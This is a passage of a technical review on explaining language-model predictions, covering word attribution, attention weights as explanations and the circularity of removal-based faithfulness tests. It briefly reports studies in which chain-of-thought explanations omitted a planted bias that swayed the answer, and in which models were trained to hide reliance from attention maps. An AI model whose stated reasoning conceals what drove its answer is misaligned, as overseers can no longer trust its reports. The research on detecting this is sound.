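Two reviews from 2024 concentrate on the inner workings of transformers, the type of network behind most large language models: *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, by Ferrando and colleagues, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, by Rai and colleagues. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) repeats an example from the second review, in which a model has to continue the text "Mr D urs ley was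 thin and bold. Mr D". One attention head, a unit that moves information between tokens, detects that "urs" followed "D" earlier. Another head uses this to raise the probability that "urs" comes next.

A heat map for the same output might highlight the earlier "D" and "urs", but unlike the circuit, it would not show how the network used them. However, the evidence for circuits often comes from methods related to erasure, in which researchers change the network's internal values and observe the effect on the output. In activation patching, for instance, they replace a value with one from a different run.

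### How much space word-level attribution keeps

The tables in Atakishiyev and colleagues' survey list 35 studies of internal mechanisms and only five of feature attribution. Another 11 cover natural-language explanations, chain-of-thought, and retrieval, in which software fetches documents for the model to use. All five attribution studies explain BERT or its close relatives, and the newest is from 2023, while the table on mechanisms includes studies from 2026. The tables list only selected studies, so they reflect the survey's emphasis better than the amount of research.

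*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives attribution a larger share. It sorts methods by model architecture. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, read a text in both directions at once. Decoder-only models, such as GPT-4, read from left to right and generate text. Encoder-decoder models, such as T5, use one part to read the input and another to write the output. Of the 24 methods in the survey's overview, six are attribution methods, two for each architecture. Six are probing methods, four use attention weights, and only two belong to mechanistic interpretability.

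Sorting methods by architecture is useful when a method exploits the way a model processes text, as Progressive Inference does (Kariyappa and colleagues, 2024). In a decoder-only classifier, the state at each token depends only on the text so far, so it gives a prediction for that text, and a single run produces all of these predictions. If the probability of "negative" is 0.4 after "the plot is" and 0.9 after "the plot is dull", then "dull" receives a score of 0.5. Palikhe and colleagues point out that this method assumes masked inputs are valid inputs, and that the intermediate predictions may differ from what the model would return for an equivalent masked text. They also describe TextGenSHAP, by Enouen and colleagues (2024), which computes Shapley values for long prompts and can score whole retrieved documents as well as words.

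Like the older surveys, the surveys of large language models disagree about how to classify some methods. For example, in perturbed masking, Wu and colleagues (2020) hide one word from BERT, then hide a second word as well, and measure how much BERT's internal representation of the first word changes. This is erasure, but it measures the change in an internal representation instead of the output. Palikhe and colleagues classify it as probing, while Atakishiyev and colleagues classify it as feature attribution.

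*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) is a much broader survey, but its explainability section still covers attribution first, before the knowledge stored in a model and the role of its training samples. *Position* (2026) argues that explainability research should put foundations before ad-hoc methods. It also argues that, without a formal definition of explainability, the only way to tell whether a study is about it is to check whether the study claims to be. It therefore used a language model to classify papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, by whether they claim to do things such as define explainability mathematically, propose a new evaluation metric or conduct a user study.

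### What the surveys present as tests of faithfulness

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys attribution across machine learning, for images and tabular data as well as text. It discusses evaluation the most, so the table includes it alongside the three detailed surveys of language models.

| Survey | Place of word-level attribution | Tests of faithfulness | Limits stated for erasure tests in the evaluation section |
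|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | One of four ways to explain a fine-tuned model's prediction | Axioms, comprehensiveness, sufficiency, decision flips, planted shortcuts | Metrics can contradict each other |
| Palikhe and colleagues | 6 of 24 methods | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, decision flips, consistency | None |
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | 5 of 51 studies | Follow-up questions to the model | Presents no erasure test |
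| Sarpong and Commey | Part of the main subject | Comprehensiveness, sufficiency, infidelity, retraining, sanity checks, planted shortcuts | Out-of-distribution inputs; dependence on the replacement value |

None of the four evaluation sections mentions the objection that Lyu and colleagues consider the most fundamental, which is that removing words is itself an attribution method.

When Zhao and colleagues describe leave-one-out as an explanation method, they warn that it treats words as independent and tends to produce out-of-distribution inputs. They also cite Feng and colleagues (2018), who shortened a question until it made no sense to a human and found that the model became more confident in its answer. They repeat none of these warnings in the evaluation section, where they define comprehensiveness and sufficiency as common metrics. They recommend automatic tests because these avoid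 human bias, which is true, but the tests remove words just as leave-one-out does.

The same section uses "sufficiency" in three senses. It can mean that a human-marked rationale is enough for people to answer correctly, that inputs with the same attributions should have the same labels, or that the model's confidence does not drop when it is given only the rationale. Only the third is the measure from ERASER.

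Both Zhao and colleagues and Palikhe and colleagues add two measures from Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) that count changes in label but not changes in probability. One is the share of predictions that change when the top-ranked word is removed, where higher is better. The other is the average fraction of words that must be removed before the prediction changes, where lower is better. On the review with "great" and "superb", removing either word leaves the label positive, so every attribution method fails the first measure equally. Zhao and colleagues report that the measures conflict, citing a comparison by Chan and colleagues in which the method that ranked best on the fraction of words could rank worst on sufficiency.

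Palikhe and colleagues define seven measures of faithfulness. Four, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the two decision flips, remove words. Two check whether the scores or their order stay similar when the input changes slightly. The last compares a model's attributions with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. Lyu and colleagues recommend none of these kinds of test, and the last relies on an idea close to implementation invariance, the axiom they reject.

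Attributive Masking Learning (Barkan and colleagues, 2024), an attribution method in Palikhe and colleagues' survey, shows why the missing warning matters. The method trains a second model to mask as many words as possible without changing the prediction, and to choose them so that keeping only the masked words changes the prediction a great deal. These training goals are close to sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Palikhe and colleagues say approvingly that the resulting explanations are aligned with "the metric of interest". A high score on that metric then shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that the method would do well on a different kind of test. Barkan and colleagues also implemented only one of the five removal rules they proposed, the one that replaces words with designated tokens.

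Palikhe and colleagues name the lack of ground truth as an open problem, but by ground truth they mean human annotation. They write that the human rationales in ERASER can be used to assess both plausibility and faithfulness, but DeYoung and colleagues used the rationales only to assess plausibility.

They do describe one test that also covers the model's mistakes, although they classify it under plausibility. Ding and Koehn use sentences in which a verb must agree in number with a noun. In "the keys on the table", "keys" requires "are", but "table" might lead a model to predict "is". The attribution should give its highest score to a noun that matches the predicted verb in number, which means a plural noun if the model predicts "are" and a singular noun if it predicts "is". The test doesn't remove any words, but it assumes that the distracting noun causes the wrong verb form, and the model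 could have erred for some other reason.

### Testing explanations that the model writes

Comprehensiveness cannot be applied directly to a written explanation, because the explanation does not rank the words of the input. Zhao and colleagues describe a test by Atanasova and colleagues (2023) that adds words to an input until the prediction changes. If the explanation of the new prediction mentions none of the added words, the test counts it as unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always "(A)". This biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, but their chains of thought did not mention the pattern.

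In these tests, as in erasure, the experimenter changes the input and treats the effect on the output as ground truth. These tests need to establish only that one known change had an effect, whereas comprehensiveness requires attributing a drop in confidence to the loss of the missing words' meaning rather than to the damage done to the text. However, they can only reveal that an explanation omits an influence, not confirm that an explanation is complete.

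Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that a model's explanation of its own answer is not guaranteed to be faithful, because it is only a sequence of probable tokens. Their evaluation section does not include a way to measure this faithfulness. Its table lists nine automatic methods, most of which grade the quality of a model's answers. In MT-Bench, for example, GPT-4 scores answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10. A model can score well on such a benchmark even if its explanations have nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

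Elsewhere they propose that an explanation is faithful if the model also answers follow-up questions correctly. They showed four driving scenes to Video-LLaMA2, a model that takes video as input, and asked why something happened, why something else did not, and what would have happened under other conditions. The model answered correctly for three of the four scenes. This tests whether the model understands the scene and answers consistently, but not whether its explanation is faithful as Jacovi and Goldberg define the term, because a model can give correct answers for reasons it does not state, and a faithful explanation of a wrong answer would fail the test.

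For medical uses they favour rationale extraction, in which one network selects words from a report and a second network makes the diagnosis from those words alone. They argue that this guarantees the selected words are the reason for the decision. The guarantee covers only the second network, since the first reads the whole report and its choice of words is left unexplained.

### Five choices behind every attribution

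Sarpong and Commey searched for literature in early 2025, so their survey mostly reflects work published through 2024. Their main claim is that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they trace the differences between methods to five choices.

| Choice | Question it answers | Methods that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | Shapley values |
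| Reference | What does the method compare the input with? | Integrated gradients |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input? | Integrated gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion |
| Conservation rule | What quantity passes back through the network? | Layer-wise relevance propagation |

The attributions from integrated gradients depend on the reference. For example, let f = x₁ × x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. From the reference (0, 0), each input receives ½. From the reference (1, 0), only x₂ changes along the path, so x₂ receives 1 and x₁ receives 0. Sarpong and Commey regard both results as correct answers to different questions about the same output.

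The value function v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. Two common versions are

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, x′_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

In text, choosing a value function amounts to choosing a rule for removing words. The interventional version replaces the removed features with values x′ drawn without regard to the remaining features, while the conditional version draws only values that fit them. The two agree in general only if the features are independent, which words are not. After removing "Angeles" from "Los Angeles", the interventional version may put any word after "Los". The conditional version will nearly always put "Angeles" back, so the word seems to contribute almost nothing.

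Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if the methods share their value function, reference, path and perturbation distribution. Before reporting a disagreement, researchers should compare these choices, measure each method's approximation error, and check that both methods explain the same output in the same units.

### A test that defines its own best method

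The survey also contains a formula that makes the circularity of perturbation tests explicit, although Sarpong and Commey do not use it for that purpose. Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues, compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that occurs:

infidelity = E[ ( Iᵀφ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

Here I is a random change to the input and φ is the list of scores. Lower is better. For any fixed distribution of changes, Yeh and colleagues derived the scores that minimise it:

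φ* = E[ I Iᵀ ]⁻¹ E[ I ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]

Every term on the right side of the formula is computed by altering the input and running the model. The formula is therefore itself an attribution method, and no other method can score higher on this test.

In the earlier example of the review with "great" and "superb", each word is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent. If the test removes one word at a time, the best possible scores are 0.02 each, the same as the leave-one-out scores. If the test removes both words together as often as it removes each one alone, the best scores are 0.157 each. The Shapley values, 0.225 each, are optimal in neither case. The model and the review are the same in both cases, so the choice of removals alone determines which method performs best.

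Sarpong and Commey use the formula to discuss how fidelity relates to stability. They treat occlusion, the image version of leave-one-out, as an attribution method that computes a single term of the Shapley average. Later, when explaining why removal tests can mislead, they cite the same occlusion formula as an example of a metric, but don't mention that it is serving as both method and metric. They emphasise the problem of out-of-distribution inputs instead.

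### The reporting checklist

Their remedy is a list of ten items that any study using attributions should report. The last column applies it to a film-review classifier.

| Item | What to report | For a film-review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Model and output | Which classifier; the probability of "positive" |
| R2 | Features and display | Words or word fragments; signed or absolute scores |
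| R3 | Reference | Zero embeddings, for example |
| R4 | Value function or perturbation distribution | What replaces an absent word |
| R5 | Path or sampling design | How the method chooses which words to mask together |
| R6 | Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Whether the scores sum to the change in output |
| R7 | Approximation and randomness | Number of samples; random seeds |
| R8 | Sanity check | Whether the scores change when the weights are random |
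| R9 | A metric of faithfulness and one of stability | Comprehensiveness, plus the effect of small changes to the input |
| R10 | Known failure modes | Out-of-distribution text |

The checklist would prevent many unclear comparisons. Zaman and Belinkov's results, for instance, depended heavily on how they combined the dimensions of an embedding, which belongs under R2. The faithfulness measures suggested in R9 all work by removing, adding or altering features, but R9 does not cover the test's removal rule, as R4 does for the attribution method. In one of Sarpong and Commey's own examples, an image classifier's attributions have an insertion score of 0.74. Insertion adds pixels back to an uninformative image in order of importance. The example does not specify the starting image, although they note elsewhere that the result depends on it.

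Sarpong and Commey leave large language models as an open problem, for four reasons. A model that writes a paragraph has no single output to explain, so a researcher must choose whether to explain the probability of one token, the probability of the whole sequence, or a measure such as whether the answer is correct. The features could be word fragments, sentences or retrieved documents. Integrated gradients require too much computation on the largest models. And when a prompt contains worked examples, an explanation may have to assign credit to a whole example, but they find no obvious counterpart to this task among the methods they survey.

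## Attention weights judged against gradients and leave-one-out scores

Attention is a component of neural networks that merges a sequence of vectors into one by taking a weighted average. In a simple text classifier, an encoder first turns each word into a hidden state hₜ, a list of numbers that represents the word in its context. The attention layer scores each state and converts the scores into positive weights αₜ that sum to 1. The classifier then makes its prediction from the average:

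h = Σ αₜ hₜ

Each attention weight applies to a state hₜ, which does not represent word t alone. Most of the experiments below use a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), a recurrent encoder that reads the text in both directions, so every state can carry information from every word. The state for "film" may get a large weight because of "dull" two words earlier. People read the weights as explanations because the network already computes one per word, and a state with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the average.

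### The rank correlations

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights correlate with other measures of a word's importance and whether different weights lead to a different output. They would expect both if the weights were faithful.

For "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTM models on seven binary classification tasks, on question answering and on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Average text length ranged from eight words in a synthetic question-answering task to 2,188 in hospital discharge summaries. For comparison, they trained models with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, so each word's state contains no information from other words.

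For each text they ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out score, which here is the size of the change in the output probabilities when the word is removed. They held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients, so the gradients leave out any effect a word has through changing those weights. They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the mean τ for some of their datasets, with one figure per class for the binary tasks.

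| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
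| CNN (question answering) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI (three classes) | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

A τ of 0.34 means that, ties aside, two rankings agree on the order of about 67% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement could be noise, since most words in a long review hardly matter and their order is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace replied that such noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, and between attention and leave-one-out scores under the simple encoder, yet both were clearly higher. They acknowledged that attention might still agree with the other measures on the top few words.

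### Other weights, same output

To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights but kept the hidden states fixed. In one negative film review, the trained model put much of its weight on "waste" and gave a clearly negative score of 0.01. A different set of weights, concentrated on "was", also gave 0.01. Randomly reshuffling the original weights changed the score by a median of 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the output, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading.

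They found such weights by a search. For each text, it looks for weights α̃ that

maximise JSD(α̃, α), subject to a change in output of at most ε

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search reached a divergence close to the maximum. The clearest exception was summaries that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words are strong evidence for that diagnosis, and moving attention weight away from them changed the output.

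A weakness of the search for alternative attention weights is that both heat maps can be partly right. In the review with "great" and "superb", if either word is enough for the prediction, weight can move from one to the other without changing it. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this possibility, but held that a model should then highlight all the plausible reasons.

### Erasing the weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They asked only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the layers after attention, not how those states relate to the original words. They tested this by erasure inside the network, setting some attention weights to zero, rescaling the rest to sum to 1, and checking whether the predicted class changed. Without the rescaling, the weighted average of hidden states would shrink towards zero in a way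 that never occurred in training.

They used four datasets with five or ten classes, covering product, restaurant and film reviews, and questions sorted by topic. Some of their models apply attention only to words, and others apply it first to words and then to sentences. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, erasing the highest-weighted sentence usually affected the output more than erasing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of documents, neither erasure changed the decision.

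Serrano and Smith then erased weights cumulatively from the top of a ranking until the decision flipped. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared the attention ranking with a random order, with the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight, and with the product of gradient and weight. Attention usually beat the random order and often lost to gradients. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, documents where the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. Every ranking also required many erasures. For some models the median fraction of weights removed was at or near 1, so the few words that stand out on a heat map were not enough to account for the decision.

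This argument against attention depends on erasure, not on trusting gradients, because it counts states as important if removing them flips the decision. If erasing a smaller set of states flips the decision, then attention failed to rank a smallest such set first, whichever method found the smaller set. Serrano and Smith define their "gold standard" as the minimal set of weights whose removal changes the decision, and they treat gradients only as a convenient way to look for smaller sets. The erasure test also favours gradients somewhat, because a gradient with respect to an attention weight estimates the effect of changing that weight.

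Models with recurrent encoders needed the most erasures before their decisions flipped. Models whose encoders mixed each word only with its close neighbours needed far fewer, and models without an encoder needed fewer still. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Serrano and Smith infer that recurrent encoders spread the evidence from a few informative words over many hidden states, so no small group of weights decides the outcome.

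### The reply and its four tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with everything else, but Jain and Wallace chose weights separately for each text, independently of those parameters. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so they could adjust 179 weights to keep a single output steady, and their success is unsurprising. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter see attention as offering one explanation, but not the only one.

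They proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTM classifiers.

The first replaces the learned weights with equal ones. On the diabetes task, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall, from 0.775 to 0.706. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a collection of news articles, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both of these datasets, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations, their most striking figures, came from 20 Newsgroups, where the weights hardly matter.

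The second test measures how much attention weights vary without a deliberate search for different ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights stayed similar on SST but varied widely for summaries without diabetes, so it is less impressive that a deliberate search could also find very different weights for those summaries.

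In the third, they imposed the LSTM's attention weights on a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not improve the simpler network's performance. The table gives F1 scores.

| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
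| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary in the last row is the fourth test. It is a complete second model, trained to give the same outputs as the original with attention weights as different as possible. For each text its training minimises

TVD(outputs) − λ × KL(weights)

where TVD is the distance between the two models' output probabilities, KL measures how far apart their weights are, and λ sets how much that difference counts. Such models exist. On IMDB, one had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original weights while its outputs differed by only 0.014. For a given distance between the weights, though, the outputs moved more than in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search, which had therefore exaggerated how easily the weights can change. And on every task except anaemia, the adversary's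 weights were poor guides for the simple network.

The third test is the most favourable to attention, but it does not measure faithfulness. An F1 score compares predictions with human labels, so a good score shows that the weights pick out words that are useful for the task, but the LSTM could still have relied on other words. Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines exclude human labels from tests of faithfulness for this reason. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can still serve as a plausible explanation, but that the adversarial models should concern anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation" from it.

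Later work suggests that the choice of task mattered. In a manual check of samples, *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that shuffling the weights left most predictions correct when the input was a single text, but not when the model had to relate two texts. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the trained-adversary method to question answering and inference, but the method failed to produce different weights.

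### What a low correlation shows

Wiegreffe and Pinter called the correlation experiments convincing and did not revisit them. But a low correlation between two attribution methods shows only that they rank words differently. It is evidence against attention if gradients or leave-one-out scores are known to be right, and Jain and Wallace wrote that they did not mean these measures to be "ground truth". They argued that attention disagreed with both measures, which agreed better with each other.

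On average, gradients correlated with leave-one-out scores at roughly 0.5, a little over 0.2 higher than attention did. At a correlation of 0.5, two rankings still disagree on about a quarter of word pairs. On SNLI, gradients agreed with leave-one-out no better than attention did. Gradients and leave-one-out scores are also not independent, because both measure how the output responds to a change in one word, a tiny change for gradients and a deletion for leave-one-out. Some agreement is therefore to be expected whether or not they capture the model's reasoning.

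The correlation alone settles little about whether attention weights matter to a model. On the CNN questions, attention had a τ of only 0.16 with leave-one-out, one of the lowest values in the study. But Wiegreffe and Pinter note that it was difficult to shuffle the weights on this task without changing the output. That suggests the weights mattered to the model, even though they ranked words differently from leave-one-out.

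Comparing encoders gives better evidence against reading attention as word importance. Attention agreed much more closely with gradients and leave-one-out scores when each encoder state represented only its own word, and Serrano and Smith saw the same pattern with a different test. Both results fit the explanation that a BiLSTM's attention weights apply to states that mix information from several words, while the heat map assigns each weight to a single word.

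Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, used the term "agreement as evaluation" for judging one method by its correlation with another. They applied this test to attention, LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which passes differences from a baseline input back through the network) and two approximations of Shapley values. On a BiLSTM, the average τ was 0.43 among the methods other than attention and 0.18 between those methods and attention. On DistilBERT, a small transformer, the corresponding averages were 0.11 and 0.17. Low agreement had been used as evidence against attention, but on DistilBERT the other methods agreed slightly less with each other than with attention. The τ between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on SST was 0.87 with the BiLSTM and 0.05 with DistilBERT.

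Neely and colleagues reject the test rather than conclude from these figures that at most one of the methods works on DistilBERT. They argue that several rankings may be equally faithful. If two words contradict each other, for example, there may be no fact about which of them matters more. They recommend rank correlation only where a true ranking is available.

### The same step in favour of a method

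Researchers have also used correlation to support a method. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, started from the problem of mixed states, which is worse in a transformer because it has many attention layers on top of each other. Their attention rollout traces the weights back to the input words by multiplying them through the layers. Suppose the top layer puts 0.8 of its weight on state 1 and 0.2 on state 2. Below it, state 1 draws 0.1 from word 1 and 0.9 from word 2, and state 2 draws 0.5 from each. The share of word 2 is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, although the top layer's weights seemed to favour word 1. In full, the calculation for layer l is

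Ã(l) = A(l) × Ã(l − 1), with A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

where W holds the layer's attention weights and I, the identity matrix, stands for the connection that carries each state forward unchanged. A second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes how much could flow from each word to the output.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". Their reference scores were gradients and blank-out, a form of leave-one-out that replaces a word with an "unknown" token. In the final layer, the rank correlation with blank-out was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The corresponding correlations with gradients were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61. They concluded that rollout and flow approximate the words' contributions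 better than raw attention does.

The inference assumes, as the case against attention does, that the reference scores are right. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema used no benchmark in which the relevant words are fixed independently of the model. Abnar and Zuidema's results also varied by setting. Raw attention in the first layer correlated with blank-out scores at 0.69, nearly as high as rollout's best correlation. On DistilBERT, no method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.14.

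Rollout has fared worse on large language models. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, removed sentences from the prompts of yes/no questions and measured how well attention in one model predicted the effects of removal in another. The median r², the share of variation explained, was 0.002 for averaged attention and 0.003 for rollout. Part of the gap reflects differences between models, but removal effects in one model predicted those in another with a median r² of 0.451. Abnar and Zuidema had warned that rollout favours early words in models that read from left to right unless one corrects for it. Chlenski and colleagues count their result as evidence against attention on the grounds that removals capture causal effects by design, a premise that the earlier comparisons did not state openly.

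### Using the reference scores directly

Bastings and Filippova conclude that if gradients are good enough to judge attention by, a developer who wants to know which words mattered to a prediction may as well use gradients. Gradients reflect the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas attention weights describe one point along the way. Computing them takes one line of code and one additional pass through the network. Bastings and Filippova also cite Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who trained models to put little attention on certain words that the models demonstrably relied on. They do not object to studying what attention does inside a network, or to using it for other purposes, such as helping people finish a task faster.

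The best remaining reason to prefer attention over removal is that it takes less compute, since leave-one-out needs many runs for a long prompt. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines influence as the effect of removal and learns how much to rely on each attention head to predict it. The resulting method performs about as well as methods that need many removals for each new text. Agreement with removal is a legitimate test here because the method's stated goal is to predict the effect of removal.

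Bastings and Filippova caution anyone who wants to know what a model relied on that erasing words can produce out-of-distribution inputs. This problem applies whether erasure is used to compute attribution scores or to evaluate them. They do not endorse a particular alternative to attention. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed only moderately with each other in Jain and Wallace's experiments, so a developer who gives up attention still has to choose between them.

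## How the removal rule decides which attribution method wins

Researchers usually choose between gradients, leave-one-out scores and other attribution methods by running a removal test. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object that this test is itself an attribution method. They applied it to three methods and could make any of them come first by changing how they altered the text.

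### From AOPC to leave-one-out

Ju and colleagues use a version of AOPC with a single cut-off. The experimenter alters the top-ranked k% of words in each text and records the drop in the predicted label's probability, averaged over all texts. For a single text, this drop scores a group of words, as an attribution method does. If the group is one word and the experimenter deletes it, the drop is that word's leave-one-out score. Ju and colleagues conclude that the test measures how similar two attribution methods are, not whether either is faithful.

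Their own experiment comes close to this limiting case. They alter 20% of the words in each sentence, rounded down, with a minimum of one. Every sentence of fewer than ten words therefore has exactly one word altered, and if the test deletes that word, no method can beat leave-one-out on those sentences.

Each removal rule gives a different attribution method to compare with, and researchers using the same film-review sentences have chosen different rules. Chen and colleagues (2020) tested their method, HEDGE, by deleting words, while Kim and colleagues (2020) tested theirs, Marg, by replacing words with others sampled from BERT's predictions.

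### Three methods, each a winner

Ju and colleagues compared leave-one-out, Marg and HEDGE on a BERT classifier that labelled 86.4% of sentences correctly on SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

Marg compares the sentence with the other sentences that might have stood in its place. In simplified form,

Margᵢ = f(x) − Σ p(w | other words) × f(x with w in place of word i)

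where the sum runs over all words w, and BERT supplies the probabilities p. Suppose a classifier gives "the film is good" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "the film is" 0.60. Leave-one-out gives "good" a score of 0.35. Suppose also that BERT expects "good" in that position with probability 0.5, "bad" with 0.3 and "long" with 0.2, and that the classifier's outputs for the three sentences are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.40. Their weighted average is 0.57, so Marg gives "good" 0.38.

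HEDGE scores a span of words by removing the rest of the sentence rather than the span itself. It replaces the other words with padding tokens and measures how far the prediction lies from the boundary between the two labels. It finds the spans by repeatedly dividing the sentence where the words interact least.

The table's second measure, AUC, is the area under the curve of the model's probability as the experimenter alters more words. When the altered words are the important ones, a smaller area is better because the probability should fall quickly.

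| Test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete important words, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 | Leave-one-out |
| Delete important words, AUC (lower is better) | 0.526 | 0.588 | 0.638 | Leave-one-out |
| Replace important words, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 | Marg |
| Replace important words, AUC (lower is better) | 0.666 | 0.617 | 0.702 | Marg |
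| Pad unimportant words, AOPC (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 | HEDGE |
| Pad unimportant words, AUC (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | 0.984 | HEDGE |

Leave-one-out wins when the test deletes words, and Marg wins when the test replaces them with sampled ones. HEDGE comes last on all four of those measures. Ju and colleagues then designed a test to suit HEDGE by padding the words that each method had marked as unimportant, and HEDGE came first.

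The reversal between leave-one-out and Marg is easier to interpret than the HEDGE result, because only the removal rule changes. Marg's lead in AOPC is only 0.013, and the results have no margins of error, but its lead in AUC is larger. The padding test used for HEDGE changes the filler, but it also removes the unimportant words instead of the important ones, which makes it closer to a test of sufficiency than of comprehensiveness. HEDGE might have won because of the padding token, the choice of which words to remove, or both. Padding the important words would have separated these explanations, but Ju and colleagues do not report that test.

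They conclude that researchers should not use removal tests to rank methods, since nobody can show that one removal rule is the faithful one. They also worry that a method's inventor can choose a rule that favours it, and that once a test is in wide use, new papers have to compete on it.

### Human highlights and reworded sentences

Ju and colleagues describe two other errors in evaluation. One is to treat human explanations as ground truth, although a model may reach its answers in a way no person would. They trained BERT on RACE, a collection of reading-comprehension questions with four options each, and it answered 65.7% correctly. When they blanked out the questions and left only the passages and options, the model kept the same answer in 64.0% of all cases and in 68.4% of those it had originally answered correctly. In most of the unchanged cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.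 An attribution that gave the question little weight would look absurd to a person but could accurately describe how this model works.

The other error is to call an attribution method unreliable because it gives different scores to two sentences with nearly the same meaning. Sinha and colleagues (2021) changed fewer than 10% of the words in a text on average, without changing the prediction, and found that the rank correlation between the old and new attributions dropped by more than 20%. Ju and colleagues reply that the model's reasoning may have changed even though its prediction did not. With two labels, even a model that reasoned at random would give the same prediction half the time.

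To show this without relying on an attribution method, they built a two-part classifier. An extractor picks 20% of the words in a sentence, and a second network receives only those words. They then searched for rewordings that kept the label but changed the extractor's selection as much as possible. With 10% of the words changed, the overlap between the old and new selections was 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, counting synonyms as the same word. In 31.8% of the sentences, the two selections had no word in common. With 20% changed, the overlap fell to 0.18 and the share with no common word rose to 50.5%.

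These figures describe the worst rewordings a search could find, in an unusual kind of model. They show that a model can rely on different words in similar sentences with the same label, but not how often this explains unstable attributions in ordinary classifiers. Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on models trained to resist such rewordings, and excluding low-confidence predictions. They propose no comparable remedy for removal tests.

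### Searching for the best score

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, take the same observation in the opposite direction. If a high score on a removal test is what makes an explanation good, they ask, why not search for the explanation with the highest score? An explanation e* *solves* a measure m for a text x if

m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible explanation e

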